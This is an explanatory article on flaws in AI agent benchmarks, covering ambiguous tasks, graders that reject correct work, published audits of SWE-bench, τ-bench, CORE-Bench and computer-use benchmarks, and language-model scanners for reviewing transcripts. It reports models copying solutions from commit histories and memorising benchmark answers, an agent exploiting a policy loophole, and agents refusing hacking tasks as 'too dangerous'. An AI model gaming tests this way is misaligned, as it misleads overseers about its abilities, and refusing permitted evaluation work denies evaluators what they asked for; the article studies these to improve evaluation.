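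The two teams also seem to have counted different things as flaws. The Amazon list of corrections appears to follow the benchmark's order, so readers can match its entries to the tasks. Of the four tasks that only the Amazon team flagged, one seems to be listed because its key included unnecessary flight searches and a calculation. Another is listed because its key gave only one order for changes that an agent could make in any order. Neither flaw should make an agent fail, because the benchmark grades the final state of the database. Searches don't change that state, and the same changes in a different order should produce the same result.

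The teams disagree much more about ambiguity. Cuadron and colleagues judged 31 of the 50 sets of instructions underspecified, while Kirgis and colleagues found eight ambiguous tasks. The figure of 41 out of 50 appears not to reflect this disagreement, because the Amazon list has 24 corrected answer keys and excludes tasks where only the instructions changed. The kappa of 0.64 therefore measures agreement on wrong keys more than agreement on ambiguity.

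Different standards could explain much of the gap. Under their rubric, Kirgis and colleagues blamed ambiguity only if it best explained why an agent had failed. Cuadron and colleagues seem to have counted any instructions that lacked enough detail, even if the omission hadn't caused any agent to fail. The stricter standard is better for correcting past scores than the looser one, which is more useful for preventing problems with the next model.

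Even when a task's rules are complete, people can disagree about the correct answer. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, because it found a loophole in the policy. Anthropic considers the result better for the customer than the expected one. But the policy didn't specify whether an agent should use loopholes, and an airline that never meant to allow this one might prefer an agent that didn't look for them.

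### Is handling ambiguity part of the job?

One objection to this kind of repair is that real customers are vague too. An agent that can cope with incomplete instructions is more useful than one that can't, so clarifying the tasks may remove something worth measuring.

A benchmark that accepts only one reading of a vague request, without stating which, doesn't measure an agent's skill at handling ambiguity. A skilled agent notices that something is missing and either asks about it or makes a sensible choice and tells the customer.

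In the case of the customer with two credit cards, the agent should ask which one to use. The simulated customer has no instructions about which card to choose, so it makes up an answer. If it picks each card half the time, an agent that always asks will match the answer key in half of its runs and will pass five times in a row only about 3% of the time. A careless agent that always charges the first card on file will pass every time if that is the card in the key. The benchmark would then rate the careless agent as far more reliable than the one that asks.

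In many coding tasks, the agent cannot ask for clarification. If the tests expect a script at a path the instructions don't give, the agent has to guess, and guessing correctly doesn't show that it handles ambiguity well.

A better test would use a deliberately vague instruction, give the simulated customer a definite preference, and have the customer reveal it only if the agent asks. An agent that asks would then pass, and one that guesses would often fail.

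Evaluators can also accept several outcomes, as Cuadron and colleagues did for some tasks, but this can make the key too lenient. In one repaired task, the agent books seats for three passengers, and the key accepts zero, three, six or nine checked bags. An agent that added nine bags would pass, though it arguably shouldn't unless the customer had asked for luggage.

The objection is even weaker in tests for dangerous capabilities, because someone using an agent to attack a computer system knows what they want and can correct a misunderstanding in one message. If the agent fails a test only because it misread an unclear instruction, the failure is weak evidence about how dangerous the agent is.

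### Preventing ambiguity

Anthropic considers a task good if two experts in the subject would independently reach the same verdict on whether an agent had passed. The experts should also be able to pass the task themselves.

Independent solvers are useful because a task author who knows the intended reading may not see another one. The solvers should work from the same information as the agent, without seeing the key, and the evaluator should compare their final results. Two solvers may not be enough. If 30% of people would choose the second reading, two solvers will get different results only 42% of the time, while a group of five will disagree 83% of the time. Runs by several strong agents can serve as a cheaper check. If most of them reach the same result and it differs from the key, someone should review the key.

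Anthropic also recommends reference solutions, which catch impossible tasks but help less with ambiguity or wrong keys. Each airline key is a list of actions that produces the expected database, so it is effectively a reference solution that passes its own grader, yet half of the tasks had flaws. In task 16, sending the forbidden certificate earns a pass. Reference solutions work better if someone who hasn't seen the key writes them and another person checks each step against the policy.

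The evaluator should also write down what counts as success. Anthropic's rule is that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description. To apply it, the evaluator can list every check and find the sentence in the instructions or policy that would let an agent meet it. If there is no such sentence, the evaluator can add one or remove the check. Adding a sentence doesn't have to make the task meaningfully easier. For example, telling the agent where to save a script doesn't help it write the script.

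According to *Every benchmark is broken*, a post about an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, people spent an average of three hours reviewing each task, or about 267 hours for all 89. Terminal-Bench (2026) nevertheless changed 28 of the tasks in version 2.1, some of which had unclear or incorrect specifications. Many of the fixes began with user reports. After the changes, no task remained unsolved.

τ-bench had a similar history, with outsiders finding wrong keys despite its creators' trial runs and rewrites. Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues developed the benchmark, has since corrected the tasks in τ³-Bench, using many of the Amazon team's fixes and several from Anthropic. Kirgis and colleagues argue that even rigorous designers can't foresee everything an agent will do, so careful design doesn't remove the need to read transcripts.

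The repairs have also left several versions of the same test in use. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks uses 26 of the original 50 for its main results, while Kirgis and colleagues kept 25. A score on "τ-bench airline" now means little unless the evaluator states the version. Changing only the version moved GPT-5's score from 45% to 79%.

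## Graders that reject correct work

An agent can do a clear task correctly and still fail because the grader rejects the result. Most graders are programs, which are fast, cheap and consistent but accept only the kinds of answer their developers thought of. Capable agents often solve tasks in other ways.

### How each kind of grader goes wrong

The simplest graders compare the agent's answer with a stored string. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks. The agent had to find which of the top ten posts about books recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five, but the grader marked the answer wrong.

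Numeric graders usually allow some tolerance, and the hard part is choosing how much. The Princeton team behind CORE-Bench, the benchmark on reproducing published research, ran each task three times themselves and accepted numerical answers inside a 95% prediction interval, the range where another run should fall. For three runs with mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$, the standard formula gives

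$$\bar x \pm t_{0.975,\,2}\; s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{3}}\;\approx\;\bar x\pm 4.97\,s$$

If the runs give 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, this accepts anything from 0.77 to 0.87. But some code gives exactly the same result every time, so $s$ is zero and the interval shrinks to a single number. The grader was therefore strictest on the results that were easiest to reproduce. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that answered 96.12 and lost the point because the grader required 96.124991…

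Unit tests can depend on details that the task never mentions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The agent has to make one of pylint's programs read type hints, which are notes about what kind of data a variable holds. The developers' solution added a function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name, but the task description doesn't mention that name. If an agent solves the problem without using the same name, the test file crashes before it has tested anything.

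Other graders inspect the final state of a computer or database, regardless of how the agent got there, but two good solutions can leave different states. For example, an agent could make a heading bold by formatting the text directly or by changing the heading style. A check that looks only for direct formatting would fail an agent that changed the style, although the page looks the same.

Graders that check the agent's steps are usually even stricter. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, one grader for a security repair requires the agent to use particular tools to read a file, edit it and run the tests. An agent that made the same repair from the command line would fail that check. Anthropic advises against grading the agent's steps in most cases.

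Language models can judge answers that no fixed rule would cover, but they can give different verdicts on the same work, especially if the rubric is vague. Repeating the judgement helps with random mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects correct work one time in ten, a majority of three independent judgements does so only about 3% of the time. Repetition doesn't help if the rubric is misleading, because the judge will probably make the same mistake all three times.

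Many tasks have several checks, and the agent has to pass them all. If ten checks each wrongly reject 2% of correct solutions, and do so independently, together they reject 18%.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Each SWE-bench task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the original bug report and the code from before the developers fixed the bug. Its own fix must pass the tests that came with the developers' fix, which it can't see, as well as older tests for the rest of the program. Because the developers wrote the new tests for their own fix, some of them also check for the way the developers implemented it.

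OpenAI tried to remove tasks whose graders reject correct work in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, the best score had risen by only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks:

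- In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow. They insisted on details of the developers' solution, as in the pylint example.
- In 26 tasks, the tests were too wide. They checked for features that the description didn't ask for.
- Seven tasks had other faults.

One of the tasks with overly broad tests comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The developers had fixed three bugs in one function at the same time. The task description covers only one of the bugs, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

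The 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faults are most likely. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. OpenAI didn't audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. Their tests must accept at least one kind of solution, but they might reject other correct ones.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In its February report, OpenAI recommended that developers instead use SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

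This audit began with an automatic filter instead of one model's failures. The filter checked each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews of those tasks followed.

In the first review, AI agents inspected each task's code, ran its tests and studied the failed attempts. Access to the code helped them recognise when the instructions left out a detail that an agent could have worked out from nearby files. OpenAI repeated these checks several times, and a researcher then read the summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

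In the second, five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They formed an opinion from the description, tests and developers' solution before looking at the automatic analysis. They found that 249 tasks (34.1%) were broken. The 30% estimate lies between the two results.

Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. If the filter missed faults there, 30% is too low. The two reviews aren't fully independent either, because both started from the filter's list and the engineers eventually saw its analysis.

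OpenAI did both audits itself and reports no outside check of either estimate. It also develops some of the models ranked on these benchmarks, so it would be worth having another team review a random sample of tasks, including some that OpenAI considered sound.

### Why a very high score can be a warning

If 30% of tasks reject correct work, a model that solves all the others should score about 70%. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, ending about 10 percentage points above that level.

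The real ceiling is somewhat higher than 70%, because not all broken tasks make agents fail. Some have tests that check too little, so even an incomplete repair passes. Leaving those out gives a better estimate:

| | Agents and a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Tests that check too little, as the main fault | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Other broken tasks | 23.3% | 24.7% |
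| Highest score without passing any of those | 76.7% | 75.3% |

The two reviews give different totals but nearly agree about the tasks that a good agent should fail. By either estimate, the best model passed at least 26 to 37 tasks that it should have failed if it followed the instructions. The number is higher if it failed any sound tasks.

One explanation is contamination, meaning that the tasks or their solutions were in the model's training data. A model that has memorized the pylint repair can name its function `get_annotation`, while a model that has never seen the repair can match that name only by chance. Broken tests therefore favor models that have memorized more of the benchmark, and this advantage matters more as scores rise.

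However, a total score can hide the problem. The 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified would cap scores at 83.6%, and the best score OpenAI cites was below that. Results on individual tasks revealed the problem, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, a repair to Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model mentioned in its reasoning that the parameter might have been added in Django 4.1, which was correct, or 4.2.

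OpenAI then looked for contamination directly by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts to find out what they remembered. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the exact code change when given only a task's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced the exact wording of a comment from the original code. OpenAI concludes that every frontier model it tested had seen at least some of the tasks or solutions, but it doesn't report how many.

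A score can exceed the ceiling for other reasons. Reviewers may have called a task broken when it was only difficult, or a model may have guessed the right name from the style of the surrounding code. It may also have found the answer during the run. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

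Transcripts can help distinguish these explanations. Copying from the commit history leaves a command in the transcript, while a remembered solution may appear only in the model's reasoning, or not at all. A reviewer should start with passing runs on tasks whose tests require something the agent had no way to know.

### CORE-Bench: separating the scaffold from the grader

Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% within days. Anthropic attributes the increase to both fixing faults in the benchmark and using a less restrictive scaffold. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the Princeton team's account from December 2025, treats the two changes separately.

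The team had first tested the model with its standard scaffold, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then reported that the model did much better with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, and that some of the grading was wrong. The team spent three days checking his results. The percentages on its leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| Scaffold | Grading | Tasks passed | Score |
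|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | Automatic | 19 of 45 | 42% |
| Claude Code | Automatic | 35 of 45 | 78% |
| Claude Code | Corrected by hand | 42 of 44 | 95% |

The scaffold change added 36 points and the corrections another 17 or 18. The corrections included removing one task because its dataset was no longer online, which can account for at most 2 of the 17 or 18 points. The rest came from regrading answers that had failed because the intervals were too strict or because the question had more than one valid interpretation.

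The team says it marked answers to eight tasks as correct, which would normally bring the total to 43, but one of those eight, or the removed task, had probably already counted as a pass. Either way, only two of the ten failures with Claude Code remained after the review. In those two, the agent couldn't get the required software packages to work together or didn't identify the right results.

The size of each effect also depends on which change is made first. The team doesn't report regrading the CORE-Agent run, which may contain correct answers that the same graders rejected. CORE-Agent's corrected score would be about 43% if it had answered none of the eight regraded tasks correctly, and about 61% if it had answered all of them correctly. With correct grading, the scaffold change would therefore add between 34 and 52 points.

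The 95% also can't be compared directly with other models' scores on the leaderboard, which still come from automatic grading. The new scaffold doesn't help every model either. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% with CORE-Agent and 42% with Claude Code.

These grading faults had attracted little attention because earlier agents rarely got far enough to encounter them. When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%. If eight of 45 tasks wrongly reject correct answers, an agent that solves a fifth of all tasks loses one or two passes, while an agent that solves 95% loses seven or eight. Opus 4.5 also often used correct methods that the team hadn't expected. The team found that automatic grading worked up to a score of about 80%, but they had to check the last 20% by hand.

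### METR's scoring error

The grading faults in CORE-Bench could affect any agent that got the right answer. In the METR error mentioned earlier, agents had to exceed the score stated in their instructions, and the effect depended more on how the agent behaved.

Suppose the instructions ask for a program that classifies 90% of 20 test images correctly, but the grader requires more than 90%. An agent that stops when its program gets 18 right has followed the instructions, but it fails. Another agent that ignores the target and keeps improving its program until it gets 19 right passes, even if it is no better at the underlying work.

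Anthropic says that the error penalised models like Claude. Anthropic develops Claude and so has an interest in that explanation, but the mechanism is plausible for any model that stops at the target. Kirgis and colleagues appear to describe the same error. Citing a 2025 post by METR, they report that a scoring bug in HCAST, one of METR's task collections, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. They don't say whether the 16% refers to the model's success rate or its time horizon.

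METR removed 15 of the 170 original tasks and updated 53 when it revised its task set for Time Horizon 1.1. For 13 of the updated tasks, it changed only the estimate of how long the task takes people. METR says the changes generally involved confusing descriptions, tasks that were easy to cheat on and errors in the scoring functions. It doesn't say how the scoring errors affected each model.

An error of 16% could matter in a close comparison. On the older task set, METR lists Sonnet 4.5's time horizon as 122 minutes and GPT-5's as 138 minutes, a difference of 13%. If the error had lowered Sonnet's time horizon by 16% without affecting GPT-5's, and the 122 minutes didn't already include the correction, fixing it would put Sonnet slightly ahead. The comparison is very uncertain either way, because METR's intervals for both models run from about one hour to more than four hours.

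### An audit of computer-use agents

Computer-use agents use websites and desktop programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Graders often have to judge the agents' work from a web address, a database field or the state of a virtual machine. Dong and colleagues checked how often such graders wrongly record a failure.

The study sampled 158 publicly available failed runs from five benchmarks. It selected runs at random within each benchmark, spreading them across different agents and, for OSWorld, different applications. It used eight runs to develop the labelling guide and the other 150 for the audit.

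Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, labelled every run from the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots, without seeing each other's answers. Two groups of people then independently labelled the 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the type of mistake, plus 30 on which they agreed. The researchers settled disagreements by majority vote, and for the remaining 46 runs they used the label both models had chosen.

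| Benchmark | Failed runs | Agent's failure | Grader error | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena (office software) | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| **Total** | **150** | **122 (81.3%)** | **16 (10.7%)** | **7 (4.7%)** | **5 (3.3%)** |

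Of the 150 failures, 23 (15.3%) were spurious, with a 95% interval of 10% to 22%. The OSWorld graders rejected valid solutions that used an approach the graders didn't cover. Some tasks were broken, including one that required the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery information. On AssistantBench, agents encountered broken search engines and anti-bot tests.

Grader errors can therefore lower a score noticeably even when most failures are real. If an agent scores 40% and 10.7% of its failures are grader errors, correcting them adds about 6 points. The same share would add only about 2 points for an agent that scores 80%, but grader errors tend to make up a larger share of strong agents' failures.

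This audit's 15.3% isn't directly comparable with the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. Dong and colleagues sampled ordinary failed runs, while OpenAI chose tasks that one strong model had repeatedly failed. The benchmarks also differ.

The estimates for individual benchmarks are rough. WorkArena had no wrong failures among the 24 checked, but its true rate could still be as high as 12%. The overall rate also depends on the mix of benchmarks, and OSWorld makes up more than a third of the sample. Because the researchers looked only at failures, they can't say how many passes were wrong.

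The 10% to 22% interval doesn't account for uncertainty in the labels. Among the 104 runs that both models and both human groups labelled, Claude found 8 that were wrongly marked as failures, GPT-5.5 and one human group found 14 each, and the other human group found 21. The two human groups agreed on 86% of the 104 runs, a set that included every run the models had labelled differently.

With screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 14 grader errors instead of 8, and Claude found 10 instead of 6. A reviewer who has only the text of a computer-use run could easily accept the grader's verdict because the evidence against it was on the screen.

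### How to test a grader

Running a reference solution through the grader would not have caught most faults in SWE-bench. For example, the pylint developers' fix passes the pylint tests because the developers wrote those tests for it.

It is more useful to test the grader on several valid solutions by people or agents who haven't seen the tests. Old transcripts are an easy source of these solutions. An expert can take failed runs by strong agents, judge the work from the task description alone, and keep any correct solutions as permanent test cases for the grader.

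Some of these cases should be close to the limit of what the instructions allow. A submission that exactly reached the stated score would have exposed METR's error, and a correctly rounded answer would have exposed CORE-Bench's.

Evaluators should also test the grader on deliberately wrong solutions, since a grader that accepts everything would pass all the tests so far. They can submit an empty answer, the original code without a repair, or a repair that fixes only half the problem. They should repeat these tests whenever they make a grader more lenient. For example, if they widened CORE-Bench's tolerance enough to accept 96.12, they would need to check that the grader still rejected a similar number from the wrong column of the same results table.

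Both kinds of test are necessary because the two kinds of error can partly cancel. If an agent really solves a share $p$ of the tasks, and the grader rejects a share $a$ of correct work and accepts a share $b$ of wrong work, then

$$\text{reported score}=p(1-a)+(1-p)\,b$$

With $p=60\%$, $a=10\%$ and $b=15\%$, the reported score is exactly 60%, although the grader is wrong about 12% of the runs.

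A second grader can find errors that the evaluators didn't think to test for. It should regrade a sample of both passes and failures, and a person should examine the disagreements. It shouldn't rely on the same answer key or tests as the first grader, because it would repeat their mistakes. For a language model grader, Anthropic recommends calibrating it against human experts, using a separate judge for each criterion, and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence. A person can then check the unknown cases before anyone counts them as failures.

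## Using language models to review transcripts

People can read only a fraction of the transcripts from a large evaluation, so many evaluators first run scanners, which are automated checks that look for a particular pattern in every transcript. The simplest scanners search for fixed text, such as "command not found" in the tool results. Others use a language model as a judge, which labels each transcript according to a rubric, a written decision procedure.

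Searching for fixed text works well for finding error messages, because a program usually prints the same message for the same error. But it can't find a wrong answer key, because no fixed phrase indicates one.

### Building a scanner

Dubois and colleagues divide the work into seven steps and illustrate them with a scanner for refusals. The first step is to decide what the analysis is for. They wanted to know whether agents' lower-than-expected scores on hacking exercises were valid. Next, they put 1,247 complete transcripts from four models into a database that reviewers could filter by model, task and result.

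The third step is to read some of the transcripts. Researchers saw agents decline to do things they described as "too dangerous", or stop halfway through a task. A keyword search missed some clear refusals, partly because different generations of models word refusals differently.

The fourth step is to replace the general worry with a question that can be answered from a transcript. The researchers changed "Can I trust this evaluation?" to "Are task failures due to refusal behaviours?" They then listed what would count as evidence, including explicit statements such as "I'm not able to" and indirect signs such as drifting into unrelated activity.

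They wrote the scanner only after that. It sorts transcripts into the four categories described earlier, from no refusal to persistent refusal. A yes-or-no label would have grouped an agent that hesitated before solving the task with one that never started. For the same reason, the scanner reads the whole transcript. Stopping at the first refusal would take less compute but miss everything the agent did afterwards.

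They tried the scanner on ten transcripts, then on ten more, and changed the prompt when they saw mistakes. Their guide recommends defining every category in the rubric, with examples of what does and doesn't belong in it. It also suggests adding an "other" category for unexpected cases and asking the judge to write an explanation before it gives a label.

The sixth step is to compare the scanner's labels with human labels, and the seventh is to use the results. An evaluator might rerun the tasks that agents refused, or test whether refusals predict failure. Kirgis and colleagues recommend first counting how often a label appears in passes and in failures. If a scanner finds refusals in 30% of failures and 28% of passes, refusals probably don't explain many of the failures. If it finds them more often in passes, the rubric may be wrong.

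### Inspect Scout and Docent

Dubois and colleagues built their scanner in Inspect Scout, an open-source library from Meridian Labs. Scout collects transcripts from Inspect and lets users filter and search them. Its scanners can use text searches or language models. When a scanner uses a language model, Scout prompts the model to explain each label and cite the relevant messages, and retries if the answer is in the wrong format. Users can also enter human labels, and Scout shows where the scanner's labels differ.

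Docent, the Transluce tool that helped find the missing software packages in InterCode, can also apply a rubric to a set of transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues used it to audit the τ-bench airline tasks, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges.

These tools save a lot of programming, but the evaluator still has to choose the question and refine the rubric. The tools also use different transcript formats, which makes it harder to repeat an analysis in another tool. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to make the formats compatible.

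### Measuring a scanner's mistakes

A scanner can raise a false alarm or miss a real case. Precision, which came up earlier, measures the first problem, and recall measures the second:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{all flags}}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{all real cases}}$$

The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. It is close to 1 only if both are high.

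Dubois and colleagues report that, on 400 transcripts a researcher had labelled, the scanner detected refusals with an F1 score of 0.998 and chose the right one of the four categories 99.0% of the time. That is about one mistake in detecting refusals and four in choosing categories.

This result is excellent, but it probably overstates the scanner's performance. A member of the team wrote the labels, and the guide says that labellers should ideally not see the scanner's output or know what result the researcher expects. The team also changed the definition of an indirect refusal after studying the mistakes, then tested the new version on the same validation set. Kirgis and colleagues recommend using a separate set of transcripts for the final test. The guide is also unclear about which model produced the score, because it names GPT-5 as the scanner's model but credits the result to Claude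 Sonnet 4.

An F1 score of 0.998 with a single mistake also implies that at least 200 of the 400 transcripts contained refusals. Precision depends heavily on how common refusals are. Suppose a scanner catches 99% of refusals and wrongly flags 1% of other transcripts. If half of the transcripts contain refusals, 99% of its flags are correct, but if only 1% do, half of its flags are correct.

### The judges on the airline tasks

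In the airline audit, the judge models had the harder task of deciding whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault for a failure. The researchers had judged 25 of the 50 tasks flawed. The table compares the models' flags with the researchers' judgments, and the last two rows combine the two models' flags.

| Judge | Tasks flagged | Correct flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 23/35 = 0.66 | 23/25 = 0.92 |
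| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 24/33 = 0.73 | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| Flagged by either | 39 | 25 | 25/39 = 0.64 | 25/25 = 1.00 |
| Flagged by both | 29 | 22 | 22/29 = 0.76 | 22/25 = 0.88 |

The judges missed few flawed tasks, but about a third of their flags were wrong. Flagging all 50 tasks would have given a precision of 0.50 and perfect recall, so the judges were a modest improvement over that baseline. A person who read only the tasks that Sonnet flagged would have checked 33 tasks instead of 50 and missed one flawed task.

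The reviewer could skip a larger share of tasks on a benchmark with fewer flawed ones, but a larger share of the flags would be wrong. Sonnet flagged 9 of the 25 sound tasks. If it flagged flawed and sound tasks at the same rates on a benchmark with 50 flawed tasks out of 1,000, it would flag about 48 flawed tasks and 342 sound ones. The reviewer would have 390 tasks to read instead of 1,000, but only one flag in eight would be correct.

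An evaluator shouldn't drop tasks based on the judge's flags alone. If Kirgis and colleagues had dropped every task GPT-5 flagged, they would have lost almost half of the sound tasks, and two of the 15 remaining tasks would still have been flawed.

The researchers checked the tasks after the models had produced their first set of flags, so those flags may have influenced their judgments. However, on the Amazon team's separate list of 24 flawed tasks, Sonnet flagged all 24 and GPT-5 flagged 22, so the high recall doesn't seem to depend on who wrote the list.

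### Two systems that audit the benchmark itself

Language models can also look for faults in a task before any agent has tried it. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, which gives a model the task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment settings, and asks where they contradict each other. For each fault, the model has to cite the relevant lines, rate the severity and suggest a repair.

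Some of the contradictions BenchGuard found were simple. In one task from ScienceAgentBench, a collection of 102 data analysis tasks, the agent was told to use one file, but the reference solution used another. In a second task, the agent had to list drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grading script checked for drug names. BenchGuard's audits found 12 faults in this benchmark that its creators later confirmed, although annotators and subject experts had reviewed the tasks several times.

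Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, describe Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), which uses an agent that can open files and run commands. ABA has the agent imagine giving a task's instructions to five competent developers who can't see the tests. The task is considered faulty if most of them would write solutions that fail the tests, but not if it is clear and just very difficult.

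Both teams measured recall against faults that other people had found. Experts had revised 17 of 50 tasks in BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, and Tu and colleagues derived 24 separate faults from those revisions. Wang and colleagues extracted 21 faults from repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed.

| Auditor | Benchmark | Known faults | Found exactly | Found at least partly |
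|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchGuard, Claude Opus 4.6 | BIXBench | 24 | 13 | 19 |
| BenchGuard, five models together | BIXBench | 24 | 20 | 23 |
| ABA, Claude Opus 4.6 | BIXBench | 24 | 15 | 19 |
| ABA, Claude Opus 4.6, with transcripts | Terminal-Bench 2 | 21 | 14 | 17 |

With the same model, the agent that could explore files precisely identified only two more faults than BenchGuard's single prompt did. Using five models helped much more but also produced far more to read.

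### False alarms, missed faults and cost

BenchGuard's five models produced 383 reports on the 50 BIXBench tasks, many of them about the same faults. At least partly, 111 reports matched a known fault. Tu and colleagues sorted the other 272 and judged that 24 described strong possible contradictions, in five tasks. In one task, the reference solution silently left out two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models reported this omission, which the expert reviewers had not flagged. The remaining 248 reports, about 65% of the total, were mostly minor suggestions or complaints about reasonable choices. Sorting them took less than an hour.

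For ABA, Wang and colleagues manually checked 56 reports of major faults from 12 well-known benchmarks. They judged 73% of the reports correct, or 91% counting those that were partly correct. The 95% confidence interval for the 73% figure is about 60% to 83%.

ABA also flagged major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The rate was 13% for mathematics benchmarks and 42% for safety benchmarks. Because the manual check covered only 12 benchmarks, these figures are better read as the share of tasks that are suspicious than as the share that are broken.

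An auditor can also miss faults, even when every fault it reports is real. Working from the task files alone, ABA reported a major or minor fault in 57 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's engineers had examined only 138 of the 500 and found serious faults in about 82. Even if all of ABA's reports were correct, it missed at least 25 or so faulty tasks. Publishing the other 443 tasks as "verified by ABA" would repeat the mistake made with SWE-bench Verified, which was labeled as verified but still contained faulty tasks.

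Both systems are cheap to run. BenchGuard's five-model audit of BIXBench cost $14.38, or about 29 cents per task. ABA cost about 60 cents per task on average, so auditing a 500-task benchmark would cost $200 to $400. Paying an expert to check the reports can easily cost more than the audit.

### What transcripts add to the task files

Both systems can also use evidence from agents' runs. For example, a grader may look reasonable until an agent fails for giving the right results in a different order. On ScienceAgentBench, Tu and colleagues added the agent's program and its test result to the task files. GPT-5.4 then exactly identified 10 of the 12 confirmed faults, up from 7, and Opus 4.6 identified 11, up from 10. BenchGuard itself had uncovered these faults, so the numbers are better for comparing the two set-ups than for estimating recall.

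For BIXBench, Tu and colleagues had only short summaries of the runs, and these had a mixed effect. Exact matches rose from 11 to 16 for Gemini 3.0 Flash but fell from 13 to 8 for Opus 4.6. The five models together found only one more fault. A summary may leave out the detail that would have revealed the problem.

Wang and colleagues gave ABA full transcripts for eight benchmarks. The share of tasks with a reported major fault was on average 8.5 percentage points higher than in the audit without transcripts. Only about half of the major faults ABA reported with transcripts had also been reported as major without them. Some faults appear only when an agent runs, such as an environment that has changed since the benchmark's release. But two audits of the same files might also disagree, and measuring how much would require repeating the audit without transcripts.

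In a manual check of 25 major faults that ABA reported with transcripts on SWE-bench Verified, 92% were correct. This is higher than the 73% above, but the benchmarks were different and the sample was small. Still, the result eases the worry that an auditor who sees a failed run will find an excuse for it.

### Common mistakes by the judge

A transcript is a long series of instructions and replies, and a judge sometimes continues it instead of labelling it. Dubois and colleagues saw this in early tests of their refusal scanner and changed the prompt to clarify the judge's task. Judges may also refuse to analyse a transcript because of its content, which is a particular problem in a study of refusals.

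Long transcripts are another problem, because language models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long text. Splitting the transcript into parts helps when the evidence fits into a few messages, as with a broken tool, but not when the judge has to connect a missing file at message 20 with a wrong answer at message 400. How quickly accuracy falls with length is still an open question, so evaluators should include long transcripts in the validation set and report results on them separately.

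Judges also report things that aren't in the transcript. Dubois and colleagues recommend making the judge cite the relevant passage. A simple program can then check that the quoted words appear in the transcript, though a person still has to decide whether they support the label.

Some judges favour their own answers or those of related models. In transcript review, a Claude judge could label more of Claude's failures as spurious than of GPT-5's, which would raise Claude's corrected score. Evaluators can use judges from different developers and check whether their disagreements depend on which agent they are judging. If evaluators change the judge, they need to validate the scanner again, because another model may apply the same rubric differently.

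Judges sometimes make mistakes because the evaluator gave them too little information. Kirgis and colleagues warn that a judge can't recognise cheating without the full instructions, which specify what the agent was allowed to do. Similarly, a judge that isn't given an airline's policy might mark an agent wrong for refusing a cancellation that the policy forbids.

### Who judges the judge?

If evaluators use language models to find graders' mistakes, someone has to find the language models' mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that this leads to an infinite regress. Reading long transcripts several times is also expensive, and the money could pay for more runs.

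Proponents of using language models as judges argue that reviewing a run is easier than carrying it out. An agent has to act coherently over thousands of steps, while a judge only has to look for one stated behaviour in a fixed text. Reviewing also usually takes less computation, because the agent's model processes its growing history again at every step, while the judge processes the transcript only a few times.

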